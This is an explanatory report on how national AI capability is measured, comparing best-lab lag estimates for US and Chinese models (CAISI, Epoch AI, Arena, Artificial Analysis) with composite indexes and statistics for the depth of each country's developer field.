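# Measuring national AI capability as a distribution rather than by its best labs

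## How is a country's AI capability measured today?

When governments, companies and researchers compare countries' strength in artificial intelligence (AI), most often that of the United States and China, they usually quote how many months one country is ahead of the other. In Fox Business' *China closes gap in AI model development*, David Sacks, speaking as the White House's AI and crypto czar, said the United States was "only maybe three to six months ahead of China" in AI models. According to the research firm Rhodium Group's August 2026 report, *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, Chinese models have trailed American ones by three to fourteen months since 2023.

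To estimate how many months China trails the United States, an analyst takes the strongest Chinese model on some scale, finds the date when an American model first scored as high, and counts the months in between. This method compares only one model from each country, and claims of parity usually do the same. For example, Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reports that Stanford University's annual AI Index found the gap between the two countries' top models had largely closed. The evidence was a leaderboard where the American model Claude Opus 4.6 led the Chinese model Dola-Seed-2.0 by 2.7 per cent in March 2026.

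The frontier is the highest capability any model has reached by a given date, and a frontier model is one at or near it. In practice, analysts mean the public frontier, which counts only released models, because outsiders cannot test models that developers keep private.

A benchmark is a set of tasks, such as answering physics exam questions or repairing faulty programs, with a rule for scoring the answers. No single benchmark covers everything, so the research group Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 of them into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Rhodium Group's figures in months come from that scale.

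A benchmark score is less solid than it looks. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, writes it in a form that simplifies to

score = h(θ; p, r, j) + ε

Here θ is the model's underlying ability, p is how the tester prompts it, r is its computing budget for answering, j is the judge or scoring procedure, and ε is random error. The function h depends on the benchmark and its version. A tester who changes r or j may therefore get a different score for the same model.

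Benchmarks also become less useful for comparing models as the best ones approach full marks. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) reports that Sarvam-105B, from the Indian company Sarvam AI, scores 90.6 on MMLU, an older test of general knowledge that the frontier developers in its survey no longer report. On Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test, Sarvam-105B scores 11.2 with tools, against 64.7 for Claude Opus 5, the best frontier model in the comparison. An analyst who used only MMLU would place India close to the frontier.

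The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, so anyone with the hardware can run and modify it. A closed model stays on the developer's servers, and customers use it through an app or a paid connection. The top American models are closed, while China's leading developers have largely chosen open weights. A firm that has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it whatever the developer or its government later decides, so one country's developers can permanently increase the capability of another country's firms.

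### Developers and users

A national figure could describe a country's AI developers (the organisations that train models) or its AI users (the firms, public bodies and people that apply them). Some companies belong to both groups, but a country can be strong in one and weak in the other.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out audits and studies for Congress, compares countries using a framework that separates AI development from deployment. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) defines development as creating and refining AI systems and deployment as adopting them for practical use. A country may compete through either or both. A country that leads in development can be first to market with a new product, but GAO warns that it may miss the long-term benefits of deployment if it does little else. Old computer systems can slow adoption in rich countries, and poorer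 countries with less to replace may move faster, much as African countries adopted mobile internet without first building fixed-line broadband.

Users can choose AI models developed in other countries. Rhodium Group reports that Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, nearly halved its internal AI spending through measures that included making cheaper Chinese open-weight models the default for its engineers. A ranking of developers would count those models for China, while a survey of users would count Coinbase for the United States.

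Governments set goals for both populations. China's State Council has a target for users. It wants AI agents, devices and applications to reach 70 per cent penetration across the economy by 2027, though Rhodium Group finds this vague and hard to quantify. The months-ahead figure does not measure progress towards that target.

### The maximum and the distribution

A best-lab measure represents a country by the score of its strongest model or developer. That score is the maximum of the country's capability distribution, which contains one score for every developer, or one for every user.

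An invented example shows how much the choice of measure can matter. Countries A and B each have five developers, and each developer's best model is scored out of 100. The scores are 90, 60, 50, 40 and 30 in A, and 85, 84, 80, 66 and 60 in B.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 90 | 85 |
| Median | 50 | 80 |
| 25th percentile | 40 | 66 |
| Average weighted by users | 81 | 67.5 |

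The median is the middle score when the scores are listed in order. Percentiles describe positions in the same list. A quarter of the group scores at or below the 25th percentile, and the median is the 50th percentile. With only five developers, the 25th percentile is the second-lowest score.

A weighted average counts some scores more than others. Suppose 80 per cent of A's users choose its best developer's model and the other four developers have 5 per cent each. The average is then 0.8 × 90 + 0.05 × (60 + 50 + 40 + 30) = 81. If 60 per cent of B's users choose the weakest model because it is the cheapest, and the other four developers have 10 per cent each, B's average is 0.6 × 60 + 0.1 × (85 + 84 + 80 + 66) = 67.5.

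A leads on the maximum and the weighted average, and B leads on the median and the 25th percentile. The maximum measures what the most capable system in each country can do. The second-highest score, which is 60 for A and 84 for B, shows how the countries would compare if the leading developer in each went bankrupt. The weighted average comes closest to what an ordinary user gets.

A country's maximum score also tends to rise with its number of developers. If developers' scores were drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 100, the best of n developers would score 100n/(n + 1) on average. That is about 83 for five developers and about 95 for twenty, though the average developer scores 50 in both cases. A country with a higher maximum may therefore have better developers or just more of them.

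Analysts use a country's top score partly because it is the one they can get. The Indian government supports 12 organisations to build foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products use. Agarwal and Jain found that only Sarvam AI published results across several fields and that most of the others published none in the fields the study covered. They note that a missing score does not prove a missing capability. Independent testing has gaps too. METR, a nonprofit, estimates how long a task an AI system can complete. In Costa's sample of 62 systems, METR had measured 26, all closed, and none of the 35 open-weight systems. The sample was not a census, but it suggests that analysts can compare little of the distribution on one scale.

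### Composite national indexes

The other common approach is to collect many indicators for each country, convert them to one scale and combine them into a single score. *The State of the Art of Existing AI Indexes* (Puerta Pereira, 2025) describes nine projects that track AI across countries, seven of which produce such a score.

Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool is among the best documented. Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024), in *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool*, define vibrancy as the level of activity, development and impact of AI in a country. Their edition covers 36 countries with 42 indicators in eight groups, or pillars. The indicators include journal papers, patents, notable models, private investment, job postings, AI laws, social media posts about AI, supercomputers and internet speed. For each indicator the tool rescales a country's value x to

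100 × (x − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

where the lowest and highest are the extreme values among all the countries. A weighted average of the indicators gives a score for each pillar, and a weighted average of the pillars gives the total. Four senior members of the Stanford team each proposed weights from 0 to 10, and the tool uses the median of their proposals unless the reader sets others. Where a country has no figure, the tool fills in the median of the other countries. For 2023 the United States came out at 70.06, China at 40.17 and the United Kingdom at 27.21.

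The rescaling makes each score relative to the leader. Caixin Global reports that American private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in 2025, 23 times the Chinese figure. If the lowest country's investment is near zero, China would score about 4 out of 100 on that indicator, and its score would fall the following year if American investment grew and Chinese investment did not.

Fattorini and colleagues considered including the percentage of businesses that use AI but dropped it because the surveys covered too few countries. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, did count workers in firms that adopt AI, according to GAO, but its comparison covered only China, the European Union and the United States.

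*The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025) extended the data through 2024 and shortened the list of indicators. AI Spectrum India's *India Ranks Third in Global AI Vibrancy Index* gives the new total as 23, in seven pillars. The 2025 edition ranked India third, behind the United States and China, with skills and hiring counting in its favour. Compared with the score of 11.2 on Humanity's Last Exam, this ranking shows how much a composite index and a best-lab measure can differ.

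The Global AI Index from Tortoise Media, a British news organisation, is broader. Its 2024 edition uses weighted sums to combine 122 indicators for 83 countries under the headings of investment, innovation and implementation. Puerta Pereira notes that a great many of the indicators do not concern AI as such. GAO's list of the indicators includes significant machine-learning systems, imports of integrated circuits, the cost of visas for skilled technology workers and the share of the population with electricity.

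Rhodium Group divides the technology behind AI into eight layers: critical raw materials, energy, semiconductors, cloud infrastructure, AI models, connectivity, connected devices, and digital applications. For most layers, it converts shares of world supply into scores from 0 (dependent) to 4 (dominant), then averages them into a score for the layer. For example, the United States and its partners supply 98 per cent of ion implanters, which are machines used to make chips, and score 3.9 for them. They score 3.2 in semiconductors overall, against 0.6 for China, but only 0.3 in raw materials, where China scores 3.0. Keeping the layers separate prevents a lead in one from hiding a shortage in another.

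Within the AI models layer, however, Rhodium Group averages benchmark results with the share of open-weight downloads. The bloc and China both score 2.7, but China trails the United States on benchmarks and leads it in downloads, by 41 per cent to 31 per cent in 2025.

All three indexes cover far more than a best-lab measure does, but their breadth comes from combining different kinds of indicator. A distribution would show how capability is spread across developers or users. Investment, papers and chips mostly enter the indexes as national totals, which don't show how they are divided among a country's organisations. One company with $100 billion in investment adds the same amount as ten companies with $10 billion each. China's 41 per cent share of downloads came to a little over 2 billion, and about nine-tenths of those were of models from two developers, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

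Averaging indicators also lets a high score on one make up for a low score on another, so a country with no frontier developer can climb the ranking by publishing more papers. Papers, money and chips are mostly inputs, and two countries with the same inputs may differ widely in how well they turn them into models or everyday use.

GAO advises analysts to choose the outcome they care about before they choose any indicator. Three outcomes matter most when measuring the spread of capability. Deployment risk is the chance that AI systems in use will cause harm, and it depends on which models organisations run, how many organisations run them and how carefully. Catch-up speed is how fast developers and users behind the frontier close the gap, and it may depend on how many capable organisations a country has as well as on its best one. Strategic forecasts are predictions about which country will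 gain economic or military advantage from AI. In Rhodium Group's unfavourable scenario for 2035, Chinese open-weight models handle a growing share of the world's AI use, but the United States would still lead on a best-lab measure because its developers keep a slight edge at the frontier.

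## How far behind is the best Chinese model, and why do estimates differ?

On 1 May 2026 the US government's AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CAISI (2026) put the model about eight months behind the American frontier and explained its method, so the evaluation shows what a careful best-lab measure involves.

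### How CAISI turns test answers into months

An exam score depends on the exam as well as the student. Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, separates the two by estimating every student's ability and every question's difficulty together. CAISI treats AI models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

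p = σ(θ − δ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

The odds that a model succeeds at a task, p / (1 − p), equal e^(θ − δ), where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty therefore succeeds half the time. If one model has higher ability than another, its odds of success are higher by the same factor on every task.

CAISI fitted this formula to results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks in five domains: cyber security, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It gave each domain equal weight, and each benchmark equal weight within its domain. It scaled the abilities so that every 200 points triple the odds. It then plotted each country's best released models by date and fitted a trend line for each country. The lag is the horizontal distance between the two lines, roughly eight months. Comparing individual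 models gives a similar lag, because DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out about eight months earlier.

DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 points, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task, so the 460-point gap makes GPT-5.5's odds about 12.5 times as high (3^2.3). If DeepSeek V4 Pro has a 50 per cent chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5's chance would be 93 per cent. It would be 58 per cent if DeepSeek's chance were 10 per cent, and 99 per cent if DeepSeek's were 90 per cent. With CAISI's margin of 28 points on each score, the factor of 12.5 becomes a range of about 10 to 16.

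The raw scores, in per cent of tasks solved, look less dramatic.

| Benchmark | Domain | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber security | 71 | 32 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract reasoning | 79 | 46 |
| PortBench | Software engineering | 78 | 44 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 81 | 74 |
| FrontierScience | Natural sciences | 79 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Natural sciences | 96 | 90 |
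| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 100 | 97 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99 | 96 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96 | 96 |

Even the widest gap, on CTF-Archive-Diamond, is only about a fivefold difference in odds. The overall factor is larger partly because it describes a single task of fixed difficulty. A benchmark's percentage also includes tasks that both models solve or both fail, so it understates the difference between them.

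### Epoch AI's lag

Epoch AI measures the same lag on the ECI. It found that every model at the frontier since 2023 was American and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

The ECI's method resembles CAISI's but uses whole benchmarks instead of single tasks. It assumes that a model's accuracy on a benchmark rises roughly linearly with its capability (*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, 2025). Each benchmark has its own difficulty and slope, which measures how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. CAISI's formula has no slope and assumes that all tasks separate models equally well.

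The seven-month average and the eight-month estimate are close, given how differently CAISI and Epoch AI built their scales. Other experts give wide ranges. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put China three to 12 months behind, according to Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), which includes a Chinese translation of the think tank's report.

### Percentages

Two of the most quoted estimates are percentages, and they make China look much closer. Stanford's gap of 2.7 per cent comes from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. Fortune (2026) reports that the American lead was 39 points in March 2026, down from more than 300 in May 2023. On the usual convention for such ratings, a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a vote, so a 39-point lead means that voters prefer the American model about 56 per cent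 of the time. Arena measures which answers people like, and two models can write equally pleasing answers even if only one can finish a long and difficult job.

The percentage gap means little because the zero on Arena's scale is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would shrink the gap from 2.7 to 1.6 per cent without changing any prediction about votes. The same calculation with CAISI's scores would put DeepSeek V4 Pro 37 per cent behind GPT-5.5. Epoch AI warns that ECI values are meaningful only in comparisons between models.

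China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports a similar figure from Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial data company. The gap between the two countries' top models fell from 15 per cent early in 2026 to 9 per cent in May and about 3 per cent after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. The newspaper doesn't name the index behind these percentages, so readers can't convert them into odds or months. The downward trend is more informative than the size of the gap if Bloomberg Intelligence used the same index throughout.

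Converting a gap in points into months requires an estimate of how fast the frontier is rising. Epoch AI found that the ECI frontier rose by 14 points a year after September 2024, when the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared. At that rate, a gap of 8 points equals about seven months. Yet when Epoch AI compared open-weight with closed models from January 2026, it reported an average gap of 8 points and an average lag of only four months. The frontier jumps when developers release models, so the lag in months depends on whether it has just jumped.

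The pace of improvement may also be changing. In *研究显示美企AI模型能力加速提升*, Wu Xiaoling (2026) reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua on an 11-week study of Anthropic by METR, which found that by the end of October 2026 the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks at perhaps twice their rate between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic removed some material before publication, and METR's researchers thought the cuts included most of the evidence that mattered for their conclusion. If the estimate is right, a three-month lag in late 2026 is as large a gap in capability as a six-month lag was in 2025.

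### Looking back and looking forward

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) distinguishes two lags that people often confuse. The backward-looking lag is how long ago the leader reached the follower's current capability. The forward-looking lag is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current capability. CAISI, Epoch AI and almost everyone else who quotes a lag in months mean the backward-looking one.

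If both countries improve steadily, the backward-looking lag is the gap divided by the leader's rate of improvement, and the forward-looking lag is the gap divided by the follower's. If the gap is 8 points, the leader gains 14 points a year and the follower gains 10, the backward-looking lag is about seven months and the forward-looking lag is nearly ten. The two are equal only when both countries improve at the same rate. The backward-looking lag can be measured, while the forward-looking lag is a forecast that depends on assumptions about computing power, talent and how much AI speeds up research.

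Measuring the backward-looking lag still requires a choice, because a new Chinese model's score rarely matches an earlier American model's exactly. An analyst can compare it with the American model just above it, which understates the lag, or the one just below, which overstates it. Fitting trend lines, as CAISI does, avoids that choice, but a trend line is slow to reflect a sudden improvement.

The date of the calculation matters too. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a Progress Index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which keeps a common scale over time. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. When Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, the lag was 64 days. This backward-looking lag grows by a day every day until the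 follower releases a better model, then drops.

Raschka compared open-weight models with proprietary ones, so his figure describes China only because a Chinese model led the open-weight group. A closed Chinese model with a higher score would shorten China's lag. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The size of the gap also depends on the unit. Claude Fable 5.2 led with a score of 368, which put Kimi three months behind in time, or 8 per cent behind in score by Stanford's method.

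### Choosing and weighting the tests

A model tends to look better on tests its developer chose. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI's tests put it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old, so CAISI's estimate of the lag was about six months longer.

A developer can choose to publish results that favour its model and can train towards well-known public tests. Held-out tests, whose questions the developer has not seen, guard against both. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench, none of which DeepSeek had reported, V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by an average of 35 percentage points. On the other six benchmarks in CAISI's table, it trailed by an average of 4 points. Training towards public tests could explain the difference, but so could the high scores on the three mathematics tests,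 where both models solved at least 96 per cent of the problems, leaving little room for a gap.

*Close, But How Close?* (2026), from the AI safety research programme SPAR, compared 194 pairs of self-reported and independent scores. Developers' own figures were 5.0 percentage points higher on average, with no statistically significant difference between American and Chinese developers. An error of that size matters because the gap between the two countries' best models is small, ranging from 1.4 to 6.8 per cent on SPAR's three measures.

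How an index weights its tests matters as much as which tests it uses. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes an index, separate from the Progress Index, that covers knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. Each counts for a quarter, according to Raschka's guide to the index. CAISI gives a fifth of the weight each to cyber security and abstract reasoning, which are not separate categories at Artificial Analysis. A model that is good at office work and coding but weak at hacking will look closer to the frontier on the Artificial Analysis index than on CAISI's.

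### Objections to CAISI's method

In a Hacker News discussion, *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*, one commenter accepted that DeepSeek might be tuned to public tests, but said a less charitable reader would see American models winning on tests that only the American government can run. An evaluator could also unintentionally bias the result by looking harder for faults when one country's model does badly.

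CAISI can fairly answer part of this. It committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, ran DeepSeek V4 Pro with the developer's recommended settings, and reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond to check its set-up. The ARC Prize Foundation built ARC-AGI-2, where the gap was 33 points. CAISI developed CTF-Archive-Diamond, but from 285 challenges on a platform run by Arizona State University. Only PortBench is both CAISI's own and fully non-public. Publishing its questions would soon ruin it as a held-out test, so outsiders have to accept either some secrecy or contaminated scores.

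The weighting is harder to defend. Cyber security and abstract reasoning each have a single benchmark in the DeepSeek evaluation, and PortBench is one of two in software engineering. Under CAISI's rule, these three benchmarks, which show the large gaps, would carry 20, 20 and 10 per cent of the weight among the nine it ran, or half in total. The full calculation used 16 benchmarks, so the exact shares differ, but the eight-month figure clearly depends on a few tests. One of those results is less certain than it looks, because CAISI ran DeepSeek on only a sample of the CTF-Archive-Diamond tasks and estimated the rest of the score from its statistical model. The 28-point margin doesn't cover any of this, because it measures how precisely CAISI estimated ability on its chosen tests, not how much the result would change with different ones.

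CAISI also assumes that one number can describe a model. Under its formula, a model that beats another on mathematics should beat it by the same factor on hacking, but DeepSeek V4 Pro's scores in the table don't fit that pattern. CAISI chose the formula because it is simple and predicts results well. Researchers at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency, have made a more general case for such methods. They tested 22 models on three benchmarks and found that a related family of statistical models estimated accuracy correctly and measured uncertainty more efficiently than methods that don't use a statistical model. This supports using item response theory instead of averaging raw percentages, but it doesn't settle which tests to include.

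### Models that developers have not released

All of these estimates count released models, but a developer's best internal model may be months ahead of the best one it sells. For example, according to scaling01, Anthropic's employees had access to Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, and the company launched it through a limited programme on 7 April. Claude Fable 5, which scores almost the same on the ECI, was released more widely on 9 June.

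The estimated lag can range from about five months to more than eight, depending on which of those three dates an analyst uses for the arrival of that level of capability. On Raschka's index, Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, had passed Fable 5 by 4 November, 148 days after the June release. If Mythos Preview was as strong as Fable 5 on this index too, the lag is 211 days from the April launch and 253 from the first internal use.

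Chinese developers also have finished models they haven't released, but perhaps hold them for less time. A commenter in a forum thread, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, guessed that Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 within a couple of weeks of finishing it and put the true gap at about six months. Scaling01 suggests that more thorough safety testing at American companies could add a month to the real lag. Both figures are at best informed guesses, because outsiders rarely learn when a developer finished training.

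Whether private models should count depends on the purpose. For an ordinary business, only the released frontier matters. For a forecast of which country will first use AI to build better AI, the private frontier matters more, because developers can use a model in their own research before they sell it.

### One model, many lags

Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced on 16 July 2026, shows the combined effect of these choices. *China just erased America's AI lead* (Axios, 2026) reported that K3 had beaten Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in a test of front-end coding. Until then, American leaders had been reassured by estimates of a six-to-12-month lead. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had "caught up in frontier AI" (quoted in Flanders-China, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*). On the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot chose to publish, scaling01 counted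 19 wins for K3 over GPT-5.6 Sol and 12 over Fable 5. Moonshot included no cyber security or long-document tests, and 24 of the 35 concerned vision or agents. On FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older.

Two experienced commentators judged the lag without relying on any single index. Nathan Lambert, in his newsletter Interconnects, thought it had shrunk from a debated six to nine months to perhaps three to five. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, said that K3 was at least four months behind and probably six, and that each month now brought more progress than before.

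| Estimate of Kimi K3's lag | Basis | Months |
|---|---|---|
| scaling01 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, nearest models | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Raschka | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 3.1 |
| Interconnects | Judgement | 3 to 5 |
| scaling01 | ECI, nearest models | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Mowshowitz | Judgement | 4 or more, probably 6 |
| scaling01 | ECI, trend lines | 6.1 |
| scaling01 | ECI, forward-looking lag to Mythos Preview | 11 |

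The first two rows differ partly because Raschka counts from the day a developer publishes the weights, while scaling01 counts from the announcement. K3's weights were scheduled for release 11 days after its announcement. Most of the remaining difference comes from the scale.

Even if everyone agreed to use the ECI, statistical error alone would produce a wide range of estimates. Scaling01 estimated K3's score at 155.5, with a 90 per cent interval from 153.9 to 158.2. On Epoch AI's scores for American models, the bottom of that interval matches GPT-5.2 Pro, from December 2025, and the top matches GPT-5.5, from April 2026. That puts K3 between three and seven months behind, without allowing for error in the American scores, a different choice of tests, or unreleased models from Anthropic or OpenAI.

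Newer results have not narrowed the range. UK AISI and the US CAISI found Kimi K3 well below the latest frontier models at hacking in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (4 December 2026) reports both Raschka's figure of 93 days and a gap of 11 to 12 points on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index.

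All the general indexes still rank an American model first, so the direction of the gap is much more certain than its size. During 2026, the backward-looking lag for the best released Chinese model could reasonably be anywhere from one to eight months. A reported change of two or three months is therefore hard to distinguish from noise unless both estimates use the same index, dating rule and kind of model.

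## How many strong developers does each country have?

A lag in months compares one American model with one Chinese model and leaves out every other developer. A country's depth is the number of its developers within a stated distance of the frontier, and China is reputed to have more depth than the United States.

In the Fortune essay *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) describes the American frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Other American companies, including xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia, also build their own models. In China, Gul finds dozens of companies producing competitive models, often from unexpected places. DeepSeek began as a side project at a hedge fund, and Z.ai came out of Tsinghua University. Xiaomi, which makes phones and household goods, released its first MiMo models in 2025. The food-delivery company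 Meituan released LongCat 2.0, trained entirely on Chinese chips, in June 2026.

Gul concludes that China does not depend on any single company, since the country would stay at the frontier even if one or two of its companies stumbled badly. Having many strong developers also makes strategic surprise more likely. Gul doubts that any one Chinese company will beat the American leaders at everything and expects different companies to lead in different areas, as TikTok's owner, ByteDance, has done in video generation with Seedance.

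Much of Gul's evidence for the strength of the newcomers comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers rent access to many companies' models. Within a year, Xiaomi's models handled nearly a fifth of its text, and LongCat reached the top three in the month of its release. China Daily lists DeepSeek, Z.ai, Tencent and Xiaomi among the developers of OpenRouter's ten most-used models in early October 2026. These figures show that many Chinese developers have customers, but they are weak evidence of capability because cheap models attract heavy use and the figures exclude customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

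Counts of strong developers do not reach the dozens. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, finds at least seven Chinese developers with formidable systems for coding, reasoning and other tasks.

### Stanford's six companies

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) shows four companies, all American, within 25 rating points of one another on the voting website Arena in March 2026: Anthropic (1,503), xAI (1,495), Google (1,494) and OpenAI (1,481). The report also puts two Chinese companies, Alibaba (1,449) and DeepSeek (1,424), in the "top tier", and the six together span 79 points. A 22-point lead, like Anthropic's over OpenAI, wins about 53 per cent of votes, and a 79-point lead, like Anthropic's over DeepSeek, wins about 61 per cent. People often misquote the report as placing all six companies within 25 points, as UNU, the United Nations University,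 did in its summary.

The six are not the top six either, because Stanford's charts also give ratings of 1,464 for ByteDance's best model and 1,454 for Z.ai's, both above Alibaba's. The four Chinese developers were therefore spread over 40 points, compared with 22 for the four American leaders. The third-best American developer led the third-best Chinese one by 45 points, slightly more than the 39 points between the two countries' best. Stanford's charts omit some developers, such as Moonshot, so the third-best Chinese developer's rating may actually have been higher.

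### Statistics for depth

Any statistic for a country's field should count each developer once, by its best model. Otherwise OpenAI alone could fill several of the top places with versions of GPT. Five statistics are useful:

- The best score, which is the ordinary best-lab measure.
- The third-best score, which shows what a country would have left if its two leaders failed.
- The gap from first to third, which shows how closely the leaders are packed. A small gap can mean strong followers or a weak leader.
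- The number of developers within six months of the frontier, which is a measure of depth. On the ECI, where the frontier rises by about 14 points a year, six months equals 7 points.
- The compute-weighted average, which multiplies each developer's score by its share of the country's computing power and adds up the results. It rewards a country whose chips are in the hands of its best developers.

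In Epoch AI's scores from December 2025, the three highest-scoring American developers were Google (Gemini 3 Pro, 154.0), OpenAI (GPT-5.2, 152.0) and Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.5, 149.9). The top three in China were Alibaba (Qwen3-Max, 145.3), Moonshot (Kimi K2 Thinking, 145.1) and DeepSeek (DeepSeek-V3.2, 144.6).

The two countries' best models were 8.7 points apart, or about 7.5 months at 14 points a year. Their third-best models were 5.3 points apart, or about 4.6 months. Comparing third-best models instead of best models would therefore put China about three months closer.

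Epoch AI's newer data, from 1 September 2026, allow the same calculation. The gaps in this table come from the unrounded scores.

| Statistic (ECI) | US, Dec 2025 | China, Dec 2025 | US, Sept 2026 | China, Sept 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 154.0 | 145.3 | 162.5 | 157.3 |
| Third best | 149.9 | 144.6 | 157.1 | 155.2 |
| Gap from first to third | 4.1 | 0.7 | 5.4 | 2.2 |
| Developers within 7 points of the frontier | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
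| Developers within 14 points of the frontier | 4 | 3 | 6 | 4 |

By September the gap between the two countries' best developers had fallen to 5.2 points (4.4 months), and the gap between their third-best developers to 1.9 points (1.7 months). China's top three developers were closer together than America's on both dates, which fits Gul's description. But the United States had more developers near the global frontier on both dates, whatever distance counted as near.

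The compute-weighted average is harder to calculate because developers rarely disclose how much computing power they have, but it must lie between the lowest and highest scores being averaged. In December 2025, that range was 144.6 to 145.3 for the three Chinese leaders and 149.9 to 154.0 for the American ones, so the American lead was between 4.7 and 9.4 points. Better data on who owns the chips would narrow the American range but barely change the Chinese one.

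The individual scores are less reliable than the statistics. Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval for Qwen3-Max ran from 139.8 to 153.2, which is wider than the gap between the countries. Epoch AI also refits the index as new results arrive, so old scores change. In the September version, DeepSeek-V3.2 ranked first among Chinese models of mid-December 2025 and Alibaba's best model ranked third, the reverse of the original order. The gaps between the countries hardly changed, at 8.6 points for first place and 5.2 for third.

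### Developer by developer

The next table gives each developer's best score in the September data. The last column converts the gap between that score and the top score into months at 14 points a year, which differs from counting back through release dates.

| Developer | Country | Best model | ECI | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 0 |
| OpenAI | US | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 0.7 |
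| Moonshot | China | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 4.4 |
| Google | US | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 4.6 |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 5.2 |
| xAI | US | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 5.4 |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 155.2 | 6.3 |
| Meta | US | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 6.3 |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.2 | 152.0 | 9.0 |
| Thinking Machines | US | Inkling-Small | 150.2 | 10.6 |
| MiniMax | China | MiniMax-M3 | 147.8 | 12.6 |
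| Nvidia | US | Nemotron 3 Ultra | 143.1 | 16.6 |
| Mistral | France | Mistral Medium 3.5 | 142.5 | 17.1 |

Anthropic and OpenAI, both American, scored well above every other developer. The next six developers, three American and three Chinese, were within 2.2 points of one another, which is less than the margin of error on most of their scores. Without Anthropic and OpenAI, the best American model would have been Gemini 3.7 Flash, level with China's Kimi K3.

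The table probably undercounts China. Epoch AI scores a model only if it has at least four benchmark results, and its September data include no scores for ByteDance, Tencent or Xiaomi. ByteDance had the highest rating of any Chinese developer on Arena in March. In April, Artificial Analysis (2026) compared models' intelligence and price and found Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro close to Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, with DeepSeek V4 Pro just below.

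Mistral is the only European developer near this group, so losing it would take France, and in effect Europe, off the list. Most countries have no developer on the list, so they have no third-best score or gap from first to third. Their capability depends on how well their firms use foreign models.

The number of developers within a fixed distance can change with tiny movements in the scores. In September, Meta and DeepSeek each missed the 7-point limit by about 0.3 points, so a limit of 7.5 points would have given five American and three Chinese developers instead of four and two. Another option is to count the developers that had passed the best model available six months earlier, which was OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex at 156.2. Three American and two Chinese developers had done so, and xAI missed by less than a tenth of a point.

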